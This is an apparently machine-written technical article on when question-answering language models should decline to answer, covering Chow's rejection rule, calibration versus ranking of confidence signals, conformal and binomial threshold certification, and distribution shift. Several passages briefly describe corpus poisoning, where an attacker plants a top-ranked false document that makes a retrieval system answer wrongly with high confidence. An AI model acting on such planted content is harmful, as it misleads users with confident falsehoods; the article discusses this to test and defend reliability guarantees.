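# Whether language models that can decline to answer stay reliable under new domains, incomplete evidence and poisoned documents

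## How a question-answering system decides not to answer

A language model will answer almost any question, and some of its answers will be wrong. Developers can limit the damage by having the system withhold answers that are probably wrong and either print "I don't know" or pass the question to a person. Researchers call this abstention. Engineers working on machines that read printed characters already treated rejection as an option in the 1950s, and the mathematics they developed for it still applies.

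### One question, from collection to answer

Many systems look things up before they answer. The standard arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues set out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Suppose an employee asks a company's help system how long she has to return a faulty laptop. The system holds policy pages, warranty terms and old announcements. A retriever scores passages from these documents against her question and returns a ranked list. It may match words, compare numerical representations of meaning, or do both. Some pipelines add a reranker, which orders the list more precisely by scoring each question and passage together (*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, 2026). The top five passages, say, go into the model's prompt with the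 question, and the model writes "30 days". The system then compares a number that stands for confidence, here 0.84, with a threshold of 0.80, and releases the answer because the number is above the threshold.

A tester can interfere at each of these steps. Asking the laptop help system about parental leave changes the domain of the questions. Deleting the warranty page from the collection, or letting the retriever return only half of it, leaves the evidence incomplete. Passages about returning phones are distractors, which are on topic but don't contain the answer. Last year's policy, with its 14-day limit, contradicts this year's. In corpus poisoning, an attacker who can write to the collection plants a page that gives a false figure and that the retriever ranks first. In all of these cases, the system still applies the 0.80 threshold. That threshold comes from a calibration set, a batch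 of labelled questions collected earlier, and the comparison includes no check that today's questions and documents resemble that batch.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the usual definitions of two measures for a system that can abstain. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 800 questions out of 1,000 and gets 80 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%. Its base risk is the error rate it would have if it answered all 1,000.

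The share of all questions a model answers wrongly and the share it answers correctly are each easy to game when used alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model answers fewer of all questions wrongly (0.05% against 8%), but the bolder one answers more of them correctly (72% against 4.95%). Neither figure measures how well a model chooses which answers to withhold. The bolder model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only its most confident 5%, and even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong ones.

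A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between how many questions a system answers and how often those answers are wrong. To draw it, an evaluator sorts the questions by confidence, lowers the threshold for answering in small steps, and records coverage and selective risk at each step. At full coverage, selective risk equals the base risk. If the confidence signal is worthless, the curve is flat, because dropping questions at random doesn't change the error rate among the rest. If the signal is good, risk falls as coverage shrinks. A deployer then picks a point on the curve, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to do it: fix the highest tolerable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest tolerable coverage and minimise risk. Conformal risk control, a family of methods with a statistical guarantee, takes the first approach.

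### Chow's rule

The choice of a point on the curve depends on the penalties for errors and abstentions. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in character recognition, and in 1970 he published the optimum rejection rule, now called Chow's rule. Under this rule, a system answers only when the expected penalty for an error is lower than the penalty for abstaining.

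Let the penalty be L for a wrong answer, A for an abstention, and zero for a right answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected penalty is (1 − p) × L for answering and A for abstaining. Answering therefore has the lower expected penalty when (1 − p) × L < A, which rearranges to p > 1 − A/L.

Suppose a wrong answer about the laptop costs the company €50 to correct, and passing the question to staff costs €10. The threshold is then 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. An answer with a 0.84 chance of being right has an expected cost of 0.16 × €50 = €8, so the system should give it. At 0.70 the expected cost is €15, and the question should go to staff. If a mistake costs €500 instead, the threshold rises to 0.98. The costs can also differ between questions, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that depends on the input.

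To apply the rule, the system only has to determine whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.80, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, turn the same rule into a score for language models. With a threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and an abstention scores 0. At t = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. The average score is coverage × (1 − selective risk − t), so a system whose accuracy on the questions it answers is below t scores worse than one that refuses every question.

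### Calibration and ranking are different things

Nobody hands the system p. It has a confidence signal, and a signal can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. It is usually measured by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Ranking quality is how well the signal places right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores would give an expected AUROC of 0.5.

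Take ten questions, of which the model gets six right. Signal A gives every answer a confidence of 0.60. Its calibration is perfect, because answers at 0.60 are right 60% of the time, and its AUROC is 0.5. No threshold can do anything with it except answer all ten questions or none. Signal B gives the six right answers 0.95 and the four wrong ones 0.90. Its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, while its calibration error is a dreadful 0.39, nearly all of it from four wrong answers at 90% confidence. With the costs from the laptop example:

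| Signal | Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all at 0.60) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | €100 |
| A (all at 0.60) | 0.50 | 10 | 4 | €200 |
| B (0.95 or 0.90) | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | €200 |
| B (0.95 or 0.90) | 0.92 | 6 | 0 | €40 |

Chow's threshold of 0.80 works as intended on signal A, which allows only two options, because refusing every question gives a lower loss than answering every question. On signal B, the same threshold lets every error through. Anyone with labelled questions can fix this by finding that the threshold for B should be 0.92, or by rescaling the scores so that 0.80 becomes the right threshold. Rescaling cannot fix A because its scores do not rank the answers.

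Signal A is an exaggeration, but real signals come close to it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three signals on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models that were right 28% of the time. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error (0.037) than agreement between sampled answers (0.070) because it stayed near the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, its calibrated value never rose above 0.50. Agreement scored twice as high on resolution, which measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall average. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), work on signals that compare the meanings of answers has made the opposite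 omission, mostly reporting ranking and leaving out calibration.

### Where the number comes from

The confidence signal that takes the least extra computation is token probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate token at each step. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen option's number or letter can be used directly. A free-text answer usually has several tokens, so their probabilities must be combined, commonly by averaging their logarithms. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that the result depends on the averaging rule and on the answer's length and phrasing. For example, "Paris" and "the city of Paris" can score differently even though they give the same answer. Token probability is also harder to use with models that write out long reasoning before answering. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks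 Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) explains that these models' uncertainty is spread across the whole chain of reasoning, so the probability of the final token captures only a small part of it.

A variant called P(True) prompts the model with its own answer to judge whether that answer is correct, then compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. Reading it requires no access to the model's internals, and for many commercial models it is the only signal available. It is also sensitive to how the prompt is set up. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing where a wrong answer lost two points. The three versions barely correlated with one another (0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where the study had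 required 0.60). Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in about a quarter of those cases the same model passed on the question when offered the choice. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence in mathematics had an AUROC of 0.50 when it came before the solution and 0.79 when it came after. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models give an answer more confidence when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's and up to 60% when it appeared as the model's own.

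Measuring agreement between samples takes more computing because the system has to generate an answer several times, with some randomness, and count how many results match. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, then computes −Σ q log q, where q is the share of samples in each group. Ten samples that all mean "30 days" give zero, a split of seven, two and one gives about 0.80, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. High entropy is a reason to abstain, but agreement cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time, because that also gives zero.

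A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts whether a model's answer will be right from its hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally on the way to an answer. Researchers train the probe on hidden states from questions with known outcomes, after which it takes very little compute to run. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether sampled answers would disagree, and in 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the earliest probe to work did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. Such a probe may be detecting topics, which would help explain why probes can fail on new data.

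Studies disagree about which signal is best for deciding when to withhold an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of trivia-style questions, holding coverage fixed. Of the withheld answers, 59% would have been wrong when the signal was token probability, compared with 85% when it was semantic entropy. The order is less clear on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement correlated best with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence produced the better risk-coverage curve. With 50 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. All three signals were weak on competition mathematics. Nearly all of these comparisons used models answering from memory, with no retrieved documents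 in the prompt.

### Abstention by instruction and by training

A threshold outside the model is one way to abstain. The alternative is to have the model produce the "I don't know" itself.

The easy version is a prompt, which may ask the model to abstain when unsure, name a confidence level, or announce the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a threshold in the prompt and tested it on 2,000 TriviaQA questions at 0.65 and 0.85. It answered 79% of them and got 43% of those wrong, which by their score is far worse than refusing everything. Taking the same model's P(True), recalibrating it on 500 labelled questions and applying the threshold from outside brought coverage down to 20% and selective risk to 23%. A separately trained selector, which had learned from 8,000 labelled answers which ones to release, managed 31% and 14.5%. (The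 grading demanded an exact match with a reference answer and so overstates the errors somewhat.)

Models can also be trained to abstain. R-Tuning, an early method, finds questions the model gets wrong and fine-tunes it to express uncertainty on them. The more recent TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. By Chow's reasoning, a model under that reward should answer whenever p exceeds 0.5. Raising the reward for abstaining to +0.5 moves the break-even point to 0.75, and lowering it to −0.5 moves it to 0.25. These changes should alter coverage substantially, but it hardly moved when Zhang and colleagues trained all three versions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 47%, 51% and 52% of the Natural Questions set, and the spread was under five points in eight of nine settings. The models had not learned Chow's rule, so a deployer whose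 tolerance for errors changes cannot simply adjust the abstention reward to match.

In their comparison, TruthRL beat a threshold on the untrained model at equal coverage because it answered better. Its abstentions were about as well targeted as those of semantic entropy, with 84% falling on questions the original model would have got wrong. Training a model purely for accuracy and then thresholding a probe did modestly better than TruthRL, with an average selective risk 1.5 points lower and wins in 17 of 27 comparisons. This method also allows the threshold to be adjusted after training. Terven and colleagues, on a much smaller training budget, could not establish a consistent gain from any of their reinforcement-learning changes.

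### Whether a model's confidence drives its abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that abstains by itself is using something like a confidence signal or has just learned that certain kinds of question call for "I don't know". The study used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, with 1,000 four-option factual questions and another 1,000 for calibration.

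In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options, and the researchers recorded token probability and, in a separate pass, stated confidence. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would abstain on, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence, but the change around that point was gradual, and confidence alone left most of the variation unexplained.

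The third phase provides the causal evidence. The researchers computed the difference between Gemma's internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of them when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. However, the researchers had sorted the original questions by the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in the abstain option, so the difference probably also includes some inclination to abstain that is separate from confidence. In the last phase, the prompt set a confidence threshold for answering, from 0 to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they followed it only loosely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. The wording that worked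 for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to generate 20 paraphrases to find one that worked.

So confidence does seem to drive abstention. Whether the confidence is any good is another matter, and the study's own measurements on the 1,000 test questions are sobering:

| Model | Stated confidence: calibration error | Same, after recalibration | Stated confidence: AUROC | Token probability: calibration error, after recalibration | Token probability: AUROC |
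|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.037 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.631 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 | 0.107 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 | 0.079 | 0.703 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence behaves like signal A in the ten-question example. Recalibration cut its calibration error from 0.266 to almost zero, but its ranking remained barely better than chance. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, yet selective risk fell only from 36.3% to 30.9%. At €50 per error and €10 per abstention, answering all 1,000 questions would have cost €18,150, following GPT-4o's own choices €12,360, and declining every question €10,000.

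In a follow-up study by Kumaran, eight models, four of them reasoning models, answered questions and stated their confidence before being told that they could commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. Token probability showed no such gap. For the four models without reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probability. The remainder still predicted abstention but predicted correctness no better than chance. A developer who sets a threshold on stated confidence may therefore be largely measuring the model's willingness to commit to its answer.

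## Set the threshold and read what its guarantee assumes

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right, which a raw confidence signal seldom provides. A deployer can instead set the highest acceptable error rate among answered questions, then use labelled data to look for a lenient threshold that stays within it. With the laptop system's costs, answering saves money only while the error rate is below 20%, so the company might set a target of 10%.

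### Scan from strict to lenient

The deployer starts with a calibration set, say 200 employee questions with known answers. She runs the system with the threshold switched off and records each answer's confidence and whether it was right. Before looking at the results, she writes down the thresholds she is willing to consider. She takes the strictest, counts the answers it would release and the errors among them, and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is within the target, she repeats the test with the next strictest threshold. She stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed.

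She needs the bound because a small sample can make the system look better than it is. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in 22 answers would be 0.9²² = 9.8%, and it would be smaller at any higher error rate. Twenty-two answers without an error are therefore enough to support a 10% target at 90% confidence, meaning that the test passes a threshold with a true error rate above 10% at most one time in ten. This 90% is unrelated to the model's confidence in an answer. Twenty-one answers are not enough, because 0.9²¹ is 10.9%.

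One error raises the requirement to 38 answers. At a 10% error rate, the chance of at most one error in n answers is 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is 10.4% for 37 answers and 9.5% for 38. Two errors require 52 answers, and three require 65. With k errors in n answers, the upper bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur 10% of the time. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound, and *COIN* (2025) applies it to errors among the answers a model releases.

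Suppose the laptop system's 200 questions give these counts:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 5.6% | passes |
| 0.90 | 62 | 2 | 3.2% | 8.4% | passes |
| 0.85 | 85 | 4 | 4.7% | 9.2% | passes |
| 0.80 | 110 | 7 | 6.4% | 10.5% | fails, scan stops |
| 0.75 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 9.3% | never tested |

The deployer sets the threshold at 0.85, and the system answers 42.5% of questions. At 0.80, the observed error rate is well under 10%, but 110 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above the target. The deployer is not allowed to use 0.75, even though it would have passed.

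The guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a bad threshold, meaning one whose true error rate exceeds the target. Running many tests and picking the most convenient result can push the overall chance of choosing a bad threshold above 10%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that stopping at the first failure avoids this. The scan cannot certify any bad threshold without passing the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The proof works even if the error rate rises and falls along the list.

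The alternative is to test every threshold and make each test harder to pass. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, tests 100 thresholds and divides the permitted failure probability by 100. In the laptop example, that correction would raise the number of clean answers needed from 22 to 66. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) applies the uncorrected bound to many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest coverage, so it claims no guarantee for the search as a whole. If no threshold passes, its system abstains on everything.

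A common shortcut is to skip the bound and choose a threshold that meets the target on the calibration set. Kotte tried this with three signals at a 10% target. The thresholds missed the target on new data in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings, even though they withheld about 85% of outputs.

### Two promises that sound alike

A vendor who promises "at most 4% errors" may be dividing by all questions or only by the answered ones. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) cap the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Abstentions don't count as errors but stay in the denominator. Terven and colleagues point out that this differs from the error rate among answered questions.

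The share of all questions a system answers wrongly equals its coverage (the share it answers) × its selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). If a system answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, it has answered 4% of all questions wrongly, but 10% of its answers are wrong. Someone reading one of those answers faces the 10% risk. As coverage falls, a 4% cap on the share of all questions answered wrongly allows a larger share of answers to be wrong. It allows four in ten at 10% coverage and all of them at 4% coverage.

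Capping wrong answers as a share of all questions takes much less data. The rule is to choose the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is within the cap, where n is the number of calibration questions and k is the number the system would answer wrongly at that threshold. With 200 questions and a 4% cap, k can be at most 7, since 8/201 is 3.98%. In the laptop table, the rule gives a threshold of 0.80, which failed the scan for a 10% selective risk.

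The extra 1 counts the next question as an error in advance. If that question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, it is equally likely to occupy any of the 201 places in the combined list, so the average error over those places limits its chance of being answered wrongly. The argument also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss. The share of all questions answered wrongly meets this condition, because a stricter threshold can only remove wrong answers. Selective risk, the error rate among the questions answered, can violate it. Moving from 0.75 to 0.80 in the table removes 38 right answers and only two wrong ones, which raises selective risk from 6.0% to 6.4%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that the binary search Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2017 can therefore miss its target threshold.

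The guarantees also differ in whether they limit the risk of an unlucky calibration set. The (k + 1)/(n + 1) rule keeps errors under the cap on average over many possible calibration sets, but a deployer has only one, and the threshold it yields may let errors exceed the cap. The binomial scan limits the chance of that to 10%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions of their method with this stronger assurance, but they require a larger safety margin. For 200 questions, the simplest version adds 7.6 percentage points to the observed error rate, more than the entire 4% cap, while the (k + 1)/(n + 1) rule adds about half a point.

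Both guarantees depend on correct labels. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their method with Gemini Pro on a dataset with long answers, two word-overlap graders misjudged 45 and 13 of 100 hand-checked responses. They switched to a language model as the grader and adjusted it on the same 100 responses, which left an allowance of 5 percentage points for wrong answers it accepts. A deployer with such a grader would need to calibrate to 5% to meet a 10% target.

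### The least a system must abstain

Before collecting a calibration set, a deployer can work out whether a target is realistic. Let μ be the base risk, α the target for selective risk, and a the share of questions withheld. The base risk is an average over the answered and the withheld questions:

μ = (1 − a) × (loss on answered questions) + a × (loss on withheld questions)

The loss on answered questions may be at most α. The loss on withheld questions can be at most 1, which would mean that every withheld answer was wrong. So μ ≤ (1 − a) × α + a, and rearranging gives

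a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For a base risk of 42% and a target of 10%, the minimum abstention rate is 0.32/0.90 = 35.6%. Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 questions, the system would get 580 right and 420 wrong. With a perfect confidence signal, it could give all 580 right answers and 64 wrong ones without exceeding the target, so it would answer 644 questions and abstain on 356.

The formula also holds for partial credit, as long as the loss lies between 0 and 1. A better signal or a larger calibration set can't lower the minimum, because the formula includes neither. Since μ is an estimate, Kotte subtracts a margin from the result. With 1,000 labelled questions, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and the deployer can rely on a minimum of about 31%.

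With real signals, a system withholds far more outputs than the minimum. Kotte's 42% comes from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, picking out names in news articles. In an early run, before Kotte tightened the scanning rule, the system had to withhold 93% of outputs to meet the 10% target on that task, even with the best signal. Larger models help mainly by lowering μ. The 72-billion-parameter version had a base risk of 24% on the same task, which lowers the minimum to 15.6%.

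### 716 attempts to certify a threshold

Kotte ran the scan on 716 configurations, which combine six open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters), eight datasets, six confidence signals and four targets from 5% to 20%. The tasks were naming entities, answering trivia-style questions, multiple choice, and extracting fields from documents in JSON format. The exact binomial bound does not work for tasks with partial-credit losses, so Kotte compared three more general methods. Hoeffding's bound uses only the average loss and the number of answers. The empirical Bernstein bound also accounts for how much the losses vary. In the betting method, a notional gambler stakes money on losses staying below the target, and the threshold passes if the stake grows tenfold.

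Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations, Bernstein's certified 72, and the betting method certified 80, or 11% of the total. None of the certified thresholds exceeded its target on held-out data from the same dataset. When Kotte repeated the test over five random splits, one of the betting method's 409 certificates failed.

Most of the successes were easy cases. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 configurations whose losses varied little, such as those on the JSON task, where the average loss was 3%, and eight of the other 628. In question answering, only 13% of cases could be certified even with a 40% target. On Natural Questions, where the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, no configuration could be certified with a 20% target.

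High base risk explains much of this, but the procedure was also demanding. Their formulas show that the three bounds need 150, 71 and 49 error-free answers to support a 10% target, while the exact binomial bound needs 22. Kotte's scan starts at the strictest threshold that leaves at least 20 answers and stops at the first failed test. Even with no errors, 20 answers are too few to pass any of the three tests at a target of 20% or lower. Some configurations may therefore have failed only because the scan began with too few answers. A tighter bound that Kotte tried as a check did somewhat better, with 479 certificates over the five splits and six failures.

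Agreement between samples was the best signal for ranking errors on seven of the eight datasets. Its AUROC was 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on Natural Questions, compared with about 0.60 for token probability, but only 0.60 and 0.67 on the two multiple-choice sets. For JSON extraction, the best signal was the gap in probability between the model's two most likely tokens (AUROC 0.82). Semantic entropy, the best-targeted signal in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, was close to chance on everything but JSON. Kotte attributes this to a crude grouping step that treated answers as having the same meaning only if their text matched exactly. Combining several signals improved the average ranking slightly but did not allow any more configurations to be certified.

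### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The methods so far need labelled questions and a rule outside the model. Telling the model the penalty for a mistake and letting it decide whether to answer would be simpler. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed this for benchmarks, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) developed it into "open-rubric evaluation". The prompt includes the scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. By Chow's reasoning, the break-even threshold is L/(1 + L), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90.

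Kalai and colleagues tested an equivalent wording on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.90 they all scored worse than a system that refuses every question.

A model can abstain more often without applying the threshold, as Moon (2026) shows in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. To comply, a model must have abstention available as a reply, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. An instruction that merely mentions abstaining makes that reply available, and this alone can raise the abstention rate. Moon separated these effects in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual questions.

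On 500 of these questions, at a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Moving to a stricter threshold, from 0.50 to 0.90, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Other wordings of the 0.75 rule produced abstention rates between 9% and 35%, and a line that permitted "I don't know" without a threshold produced 55%. *I-CALM* found a similar sensitivity to the prompt in another set of models. When invited to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

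Moon also asked the models all 1,000 questions at five thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99, without the "I abstain" line, and compared the decisions on each question. A model that declines a question at 0.50 should also decline it at 0.90, unless its confidence in the answer has changed. Yet between 1% and 40% of a model's questions, depending on the version, received decisions that no fixed level of confidence could explain. In a further test, on 50 questions, the prompt supplied the probability that the model's answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on a 20-question version (0.46 and 0.31), but their abstention rates on real questions still moved by only about three points. This fits Kumaran and colleagues'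 finding that Gemma 3 27B followed thresholds loosely, giving its own confidence about two-thirds of the weight it should have had.

For comparison, Moon took each model's forced answers to the 500 questions and released them only when recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold:

| Threshold | Answered, model decides (with "I abstain" line) | Right, of those | Answered, external threshold | Right, of those |
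|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the external threshold, coverage falls as the requirement rises, as it should. Its benefit was clear at 0.50, where it released far more answers, but uncertain at 0.75 and tiny at 0.90. The comparison also favours the external threshold, because Moon recalibrated P(True) with labels from the same 500 questions. When the labels came from TriviaQA and the questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the external threshold at 0.75 scored worse than refusing every question.

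Earlier attempts to train a model to follow a stated threshold had failed, and Moon's only partly succeeded. A version of OLMo 3 trained at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90 answered 31% of questions at 0.50 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.30. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 90% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces one such failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. When a group contains only right and wrong answers, the division cancels out the size of the penalty. With six right answers and two wrong ones, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point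 or 9. The model therefore has almost no way to learn that the stated number matters. The paper removes the division and scales the rewards so that large penalties don't destabilise training.

This partly worked. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from 68% to 81%. A 30-billion-parameter version came very close to its targets in mathematics, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by 37 percentage points on average. So a model can learn to respond to the number in the prompt without reaching the requested accuracy. A deployer can still apply the scan to such a model by running the calibration questions at several requested accuracies, from strict to lenient, and certifying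 the last setting whose bound stays within the real target.

### What has to stay the same

These guarantees hold regardless of how good the model is or what its confidence signal measures, but they assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. For the (k + 1)/(n + 1) rule, this means the questions must be exchangeable, meaning that if the old and new questions were shuffled together, no one could tell which were which. The binomial scan also needs the questions to be independent, and fifty rewordings of the laptop question in the calibration set are not, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

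The 9.2% bound holds only if employees keep asking the same kinds of questions in roughly the same proportions. If the calibration questions were about equipment and half of next month's are about parental leave, the bound doesn't apply to next month. When Kotte carried thresholds from one dataset to another, 14 of 16 missed a 10% target. The bound is also an average over the whole mix, so one department's questions can have a much higher error rate than the rest.

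The guarantee also assumes that the document collection stays the same, because the retrieved passages affect both the answer and its confidence score. If the company replaces its returns policy, deletes the warranty page or imports 10,000 old announcements, the same question can produce a different answer and score. Changing the model, prompt or retriever can do the same. After any of these changes, the 200 recorded results no longer describe the system in use.

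Finally, the guarantee assumes that nobody is choosing questions or documents to cause errors. A calibration set records how often mistakes happen by chance, but an attacker looks for inputs that produce confident mistakes every time. Suppose the laptop system answers 42.5% of ordinary questions and gets 8% of those answers wrong, well within its target. If 50 of every 1,000 incoming questions trigger a planted document and receive a confident false answer, the system releases about 454 answers, of which 82 are wrong. Its selective risk is then 18%, even though its threshold and certificate haven't changed.

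## Test the threshold on questions from a new domain

The laptop company has set its threshold at 0.85, with 90% confidence that at most 9.2% of the released answers are wrong. Suppose it runs one more test before launch, using another 200 questions from the same batch. The system will probably pass. If questions were assigned to the calibration and test sets at random, the two sets are exchangeable, whatever the questions are about. A second test like this can expose a coding mistake or an unlucky calibration set, but it provides no evidence about questions unlike those in the batch.

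A more informative test leaves the threshold alone and changes the questions.

### Three changes to test for

The mix of questions may change in a new domain. Suppose that 4% of the system's answers to easy questions are wrong, compared with 30% of its answers to hard ones. If 80% of the answered questions are easy and 20% are hard, the selective risk is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%. If 30% are easy and 70% are hard, it rises to 22.2%, even though the model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of question are the same. The company would miss a 10% target once hard questions made up more than about 23% of those answered.

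These are shares of the answered questions, and the threshold reduces the change in them because it withholds answers to a larger share of the hard questions. If the system answers 60% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and half of the incoming questions are hard, then one-third of the answered questions are hard and the selective risk is 12.7%. That is still above the target, but a deployer who knows the error rate and coverage for each group can predict the excess from the new mix of questions.

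She can't do this for a new kind of question. If employees start asking about parental leave, the calibration set has no error rate for those questions to use in the calculation. A score of 0.90 might go with 95% accuracy on equipment and 60% on leave, because the relationship between score and accuracy can differ between subjects.

The right answer can also change while the question stays the same. For example, employees may have had 14 days to return a faulty laptop last year and have 30 now. If the system still answers "14 days", its confidence may be as high as when that answer was right. Rerunning last year's test would hide the error, because the old answer key also lists 14 days. The tester has to update the answer key to match the current documents.

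Planted false documents cause a distribution shift too, but one that an attacker has chosen in order to produce errors.

### A bound on the added risk

There is a mathematical limit to how much a shift can add to the risk. Let P be the distribution of answered questions at calibration, including their right answers, and let Q be the distribution in use. The total-variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For any loss between 0 and 1,

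risk under Q ≤ risk under P + TV(P, Q).

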